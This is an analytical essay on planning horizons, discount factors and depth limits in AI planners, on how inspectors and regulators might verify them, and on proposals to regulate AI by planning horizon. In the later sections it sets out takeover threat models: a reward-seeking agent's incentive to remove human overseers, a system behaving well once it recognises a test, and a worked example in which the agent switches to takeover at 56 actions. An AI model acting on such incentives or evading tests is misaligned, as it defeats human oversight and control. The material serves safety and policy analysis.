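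The simulator could also enforce a discount factor by multiplying each reward by γ^k before passing it on, but a planner could undo this. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 at step 20 arrives as about 1.2, and a planner trained to earn as much as possible might learn to multiply it by 8.2 to recover the original value. With a cut-off, the simulator returns no rewards beyond the depth limit, so the planner would have to predict them without the simulator.

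A depth limit has to specify a number of steps, because a rule that required only a finite horizon would allow a plan of a million steps. Poole and Mackworth's textbook, in its section *Agent Design Space*, distinguishes planners that look a fixed number of stages ahead from those that look a finite but not predetermined number of stages ahead. A doctor who has time for one test and then a treatment plans two stages, while an agent that has to reach some location plans until it arrives, however many steps that takes.

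The depth can also change while the system runs. In *Reinforcement Learning of the Prediction Horizon in Model Predictive Control*, Bøhn, Gros and colleagues (2021) trained a small neural network to choose a controller's horizon in each state, since some situations need more foresight than others and long searches take more computing time. The program scales the network's output to between 1 and 50 and rounds it. An inspector can confirm from the code that the horizon never exceeds 50, whatever the network has learned, but needs the logs to find out which horizons it chose.

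Their controller's formula also contains a learned terminal cost and γ, which they set to 0.97. Anyone who can read H from the formula can read γ too. At γ = 0.97, about 22 per cent of the discount weight lies beyond step 50, so even the deepest search relied on the terminal cost to account for a good part of the future.

Most trained agents don't have such a formula. Reiter and colleagues put γ in the definition of the problem and in the value function, but the policy that reinforcement learning produces is just a function of the state. For example, the delivery robot's best policy is to go right from every cell for any γ above about 0.72. Robots trained with γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.99 would therefore have identical policies, and an inspector could not recover γ by studying the policy.

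An inspector who has the value function and knows the rewards can work out γ. The robot's starting cell has a value of 6.56 and the next cell 7.29, and the move between them earns nothing, so γ is 6.56/7.29, or 0.9. If a neural network approximated the values, the estimate of γ would be noisy. Developers also often ship the policy without the value function. The inspector then has to rely on training records, plus some assurance that the weights came from the recorded run and that nobody trained them further with a different γ.

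### What an engineer can prove about a short search

The simplest guarantee from a depth limit is that, if the leaf value is zero, nothing after step H can affect a plan's score, even if the model is wrong and the rewards have no upper limit. With a discount factor, an engineer can only bound the influence of later rewards, and has to know the largest possible reward to do it.

Guarantees about how a machine will behave are harder to get, and short searches help here too. Take the unstable machine from earlier sections, whose error x becomes 2x + u after a correction u, and suppose that u can't exceed 1 in either direction. Its controller looks three steps ahead with no leaf value. Engineers can solve a planning problem like this once, for all states, and store the answer as a formula:

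$$u = \begin{cases} -1.5x & \text{if } |x| \le 2/3 \\ -1 & \text{if } x > 2/3 \\ +1 & \text{if } x < -2/3 \end{cases}$$

Writing out a planner's control law in advance is known as explicit model predictive control (MPC). With the law written out, there is a short proof that the machine settles at its target from any starting error below 1. Each step halves an error of up to 2/3, and it changes an error x between 2/3 and 1 to 2x − 1, which is smaller than x. Above 1, the error grows. The proof covers all future time, although the planner looks only three steps ahead.

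The number of cases limits this method. Each correction in a plan may be at its upper limit, at its lower limit or in between, which allows up to 3^H combinations. There are 27 for H = 3 and about 3.5 billion for H = 20, though many never occur. Precomputing also removes H from the finished controller, so an inspector who has only the formula can't read the horizon from it and has to ask for the program that produced it, much as with a trained network.

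Most controllers solve their planning problem again at every step by repeatedly improving a rough plan. If time runs out, the controller has to act on a poor plan. For convex problems, engineers can calculate beforehand how many iterations are always enough to reach a given accuracy. In the example, each iteration of a simple gradient method can cut the plan's distance from the best plan to at most 71 per cent of what it was. The plan contains two corrections that matter, each between −1 and 1, so a first guess of zero for both is at most 1.41 away from the best plan. Fifteen iterations always reduce that distance to less than 0.01.

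At H = 10, the same calculation gives roughly 300,000 iterations, because the effect of the first correction doubles at every step and becomes much larger than the effects of later ones. Better methods need far fewer. Lowering γ can also reduce the count by shrinking those distant effects, but it changes the controller's objective and may make the controller unstable.

Another kind of proof checks every possible course of events for a fixed number of steps and confirms that none breaks a rule. Suppose the rule is that the machine's error must stay within 10. In an earlier section, the controller with H = 1 let an error of 0.9 grow until no correction could help. That controller passes a three-step check but fails a four-step one.

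To cover all later steps, engineers look for a set of states that the system never leaves once it is inside. With H = 3, any error of at most 0.9 is followed by an error of at most 0.8, so checking one step is enough to show that an error starting at or below 0.9 will never exceed 0.9.

All of this depends on the model. Reiter and colleagues likewise credit MPC with guaranteeing that a system respects its limits, but only relative to a particular model of the environment. If the real error grows by a factor of 2.2 per step instead of 2, an error of 0.9 under the H = 3 controller grows to 0.98 and then to 1.16, and the machine never recovers.

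### What the check leaves open

An inspector who has confirmed the depth limit H must also check the leaf value, which the planner adds where the search stops. If the leaf value accurately estimates all later reward, even a one-step planner acts as if it had no depth limit. Checking the leaf value takes minutes if it is zero or a short formula. If it is a neural network, the inspector has to examine its training records and the discount factor γ used to train it.

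The length of a step needs a separate check. In tests by Bøhn and colleagues, 50 steps lasted 2 seconds for a cart balancing a pendulum and 5 seconds for a vehicle avoiding obstacles, because the controllers used different step lengths. A planner that chooses among long-lasting options could cover weeks in 50 steps.

The code outside the planner is the hardest part to check. The network that proposes moves may look ahead internally, an outer loop may restart the planner with notes from its last session, and the planner may launch a program that has no limit. An inspector can find the loop bound in one line of code, but has to examine the whole system to show that nothing else in it plans further ahead.

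Some people on AI safety forums therefore want designers to put as much of the planning as possible into the explicit search. This makes a system easier to supervise, because a person can examine a predicted state and object to it but can't do the same with a learned estimate of future reward, which is only a number. However, performance can depend heavily on the learned part, as earlier sections described.

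### Why choices seldom reveal the horizon

A tester without access to the code has only the system's choices. These depend on what the system values as well as on how far ahead it looks, and different combinations can produce exactly the same behaviour. The unstable machine, now with no limit on its corrections, gives a clean example. All four of these controllers always apply u = −1.5x:

| Lookahead depth | γ | Cost of one step | Leaf value |
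|---|---|---|---|
| H = 3 | 1 | x² + u² | none |
| H = 2 | 1 | x² + u²/3 | none |
| H = 1 | 1 | x² + u² | 3x² |
| No limit | 0.75 | x² + u² | none |

Watching the machine for a year wouldn't help, because the controllers never differ in any state.

Researchers in *inverse reinforcement learning*, which tries to work out an agent's rewards from its actions, face a related problem, since even perfect information about optimal behaviour is known not to determine the reward. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) study agents whose objective also favours randomness in their choices, which is called entropy regularisation. They prove that a researcher can recover the reward, up to a constant, by observing behaviour under the same reward with two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. An inspector rarely has a second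 copy of the system that differs only in its discount factor, so they would usually have to vary the environment.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) presents two methods for estimating a reward function and unknown discount factors together, using the behaviour of several experts who share the reward function but plan over different horizons. The faster method works only for problems with separate, countable states and doesn't guarantee finding the true values. The other can identify both the reward function and the discount factors if there are enough experts. In practice, more than one answer may still fit, because the method has to match the experts' behaviour only within some tolerance.

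Those results concern discount factors, and the theory for other ways of weighting the future is newer. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) lists earlier work on what behaviour can reveal about rewards, all of which assumes exponential discounting. A few methods infer rewards from the behaviour of hyperbolic discounters, but their papers don't formally establish how much of the reward can be recovered.

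A tester who can change the situation learns more than one who only watches. Suppose the delivery robot goes to the locker for 2 points instead of the door for 10. It might have H = 3, it might discount at γ = 0.5, or it might be far-sighted, with γ = 0.9, but value the door at only 2.5 points.

If the tester makes the door 100 times as valuable, only the robot with H = 3 still goes to the locker. To tell the other two apart, the tester can move the door and find the lowest value that attracts each robot at each distance. Each extra move doubles that value at γ = 0.5 and raises it by 11 per cent at γ = 0.9.

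Even if a system ignores a very large distant reward, that doesn't prove it has a cut-off. A robot with γ = 0.1 also ignores a door worth 1,000 points, and for any prize the tester tries, some smaller γ explains the result equally well. A test can show that a system looks at least a certain number of steps ahead, if a reward at that distance changes its choice. For safety, it would be more useful to know that the system never looks further, but no finite set of tests can establish that.

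The experiment also assumes that the tester controls what the robot values. This holds for a planner that takes its reward as an input, but a trained policy keeps doing what it learned, whatever prize the tester puts at the door.

### Measuring planning depth in people and language models

Psychologists also have to infer people's planning depth from their behaviour. A common approach is to record many of a person's moves in a board game and compare them with those of a program that searches to an adjustable depth, scores positions with a few simple features and sometimes makes mistakes. The person's estimated depth is the one at which the program's moves best match theirs. This estimate is ambiguous in the same way as the four controllers, since a player who judges positions unusually well may look like one who calculates further ahead.

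Unlike people, language models leave a written record of their reasoning. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) uses these records to reconstruct which moves and replies models considered while playing a board game. It measures depth in plies (single moves by either player). The average maximum depth ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 plies across models, with a mean of 1.78, which is shallower than people search. A typical model therefore considered its own move but not always the opponent's reply.

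Breadth, meaning the number of different first moves a model considered, predicted how often the model won, but depth didn't once the analysis allowed for breadth. A model could therefore become a stronger player without any change in its written depth, and a rule that used depth to track ability would not detect the improvement.

*Can LLMs Play Ô Ăn Quan Game?* (2025), a study of a traditional Vietnamese board game, instead defines "planning depth" as the number of steps a model generates per move. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B sometimes exceeded 250, an 8-billion-parameter model reached around 150, and a 3-billion-parameter model mostly stayed below 100. The numbers fell as games went on. They measure how much a model writes before it moves, which could include many short lines of play as well as one long one. If a regulator capped "planning depth" at 50, nearly every model would comply by the first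 study's measure, but the larger Llama models would exceed the cap by this one.

Neither measure covers planning that a model does without writing it down. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) tests for that with puzzles on networks of connected points. The model receives the network, a starting point and a target, and has to answer without writing out any reasoning. The study avoided training by reinforcement learning, because it usually lets a model move its reasoning into the text. The paper counts a model as planning at a given depth if it does better than random guessing by a statistically significant margin, however small.

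That is a sensible choice for a safety test, since it errs towards finding a capability, but it makes the measured depth depend on the size of the test. If each puzzle has two possible answers, about 60 right out of 100 would count as significant, but so would 5,100 out of 10,000.

Probes of a network's activations are also limited in how far ahead they can detect planning. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reviews probes that predict upcoming words, including one that could guess words four tokens ahead from some layers of GPT-2. In every case the designer had fixed the distance in advance, so a probe built to look four tokens ahead won't find a plan for the fortieth.

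### Regulating by planning horizon

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science* in April, proposes regulating AI systems partly by how far ahead they plan. Cohen and colleagues argue that an AI system that tries to maximise its reward, and whose operators may at some point withhold that reward, has a strong incentive to remove people from the process if it gets the opportunity. They extend this argument to any "long-term planning agent". They propose that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them. To enforce this, they suggest mandatory reporting and controls on production.

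They don't rely on testing because of a dilemma described in *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). To find out whether a system would escape human control, testers would have to give it a chance to escape, and it might succeed. Cohen added in a September 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy that a fake chance works only until the system recognises the test, after which it has every reason to behave well.

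The paper's definition covers any algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer whichever plan it expects to be "more conducive to a given goal over a long time horizon". It therefore includes a planner that searches only one step ahead but uses a learned estimate of the long-run future, which a cap on H would miss. The definition also names a feature that a regulator can look for before any harm happens, whereas a ban on "any AI that could cause extinction" gives regulators nothing to test until it is too late.

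However, the definition is inexact. It doesn't specify how long "long" is, or in what unit, and an inspector can't look up a preference between plans in a trained network. The word "designed" refers to the developer's method, so the evidence would have to come from training records, such as the reward, episode length and γ.

The enforcement Cohen described in the interview relies on other measurements. Regulators would list the capabilities an agent needs to escape control and estimate the computing power and training methods required to produce them. They could then prohibit long-term planning agents above that threshold. He called the number of operations used in training a crude proxy for capability and did not settle on a threshold, mentioning exponents in the twenties and perhaps the thirties. Systems that purely imitate people would be exempt, because he expects even a perfect imitator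 to do no more than a person would. For other countries, he suggested limiting access to the necessary resources or signing treaties with compliance checks.

He conceded that the rule would stop some harmless systems and wasn't optimistic that anyone could draw a tight boundary. He thought some long-term planning agents would be beneficial, but that nobody yet knew how to build them reliably. Language models already blurred the boundary when he spoke. He classed them as weak reinforcement learners whose ability came mainly from imitating human text, and called them "a kind of unholy hybrid". Developers have since relied more heavily on reinforcement learning, which makes the exemption for imitators harder to apply to their models.

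In *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, Osogami (2025) agrees that long-term planning agents are dangerous but objects that the proposal's only specific criterion is training compute. Modern agents do much of their planning at run time, through long reasoning or tree search, which a training-compute threshold misses. Measuring run-time compute doesn't work well either. There are no good scaling laws linking it to ability, several copies can search in parallel, and one run can store results for another to use. An agent can also retrain on its own search results until it no longer needs the search.

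Osogami therefore proposes a limit on the number of actions an agent may take without human involvement. A regulator would allow T actions in a row once there is enough evidence that sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low risk. Developers would submit a list of permitted actions, the limit, how they count actions toward it, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. The agent would track its own actions and stop at the limit, and developers who broke the rule would face legal penalties. For groups of agents, the count would cover all their linked actions, though Osogami has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance.

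This limit on the number of actions is easy to state and enforce, since a program can count them, but it doesn't restrict how far ahead the system plans. The step from T − 1 to T is also weaker than it looks, because 100 permitted actions allow 10²⁰ sequences of ten, and nobody can test more than a tiny share of them.

Incentives can also change suddenly at a particular horizon length. In the takeover example, suppose takeover requires 50 steps and then earns 10 points a step. Under a fixed limit of 55 actions, working earns 55 points and taking over earns 50, so the agent works. At 56, working earns 56 and taking over earns 60, so the agent takes over. Evidence from limits up to 55 actions would show no takeover, because the agent has no reason to take over at those limits.

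*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) suggests a broader limit, on an agent's measured "agency", with mandatory stops on development beyond it. The paper compares this limit to emission standards and limits on nuclear material. Inspectors can weigh nuclear material, but measuring agency would require settling the disagreements about planning depth and several others.

The legal triggers described in this literature don't depend on how far ahead a system plans. Under the EU AI Act, as Osogami reports, a general-purpose model counts as having high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 has reporting rules that are triggered by incidents. According to METR's guide to frontier AI regulations, developers must report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and have 15 days to report others,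 which include injuries from loss of control and a model deceptively subverting its developer's controls. Those rules would cover a long-term scheme once it had caused an incident.

Developers have little commercial reason to adopt a horizon limit on their own. The announcement of Cohen's March 2026 talk, *The loss of control of AI* (Cohen, 2026), lists myopia among the ways to remove the incentive to seize control of the reward, along with pessimism (planning for the worst plausible case) and imitation of people. All three appear to make a system less capable, so he expects that international coordination will be needed to avoid a race to the bottom. Under a treaty, countries would have to check each other's systems, probably without seeing the code or training records from which a horizon limit can be read.
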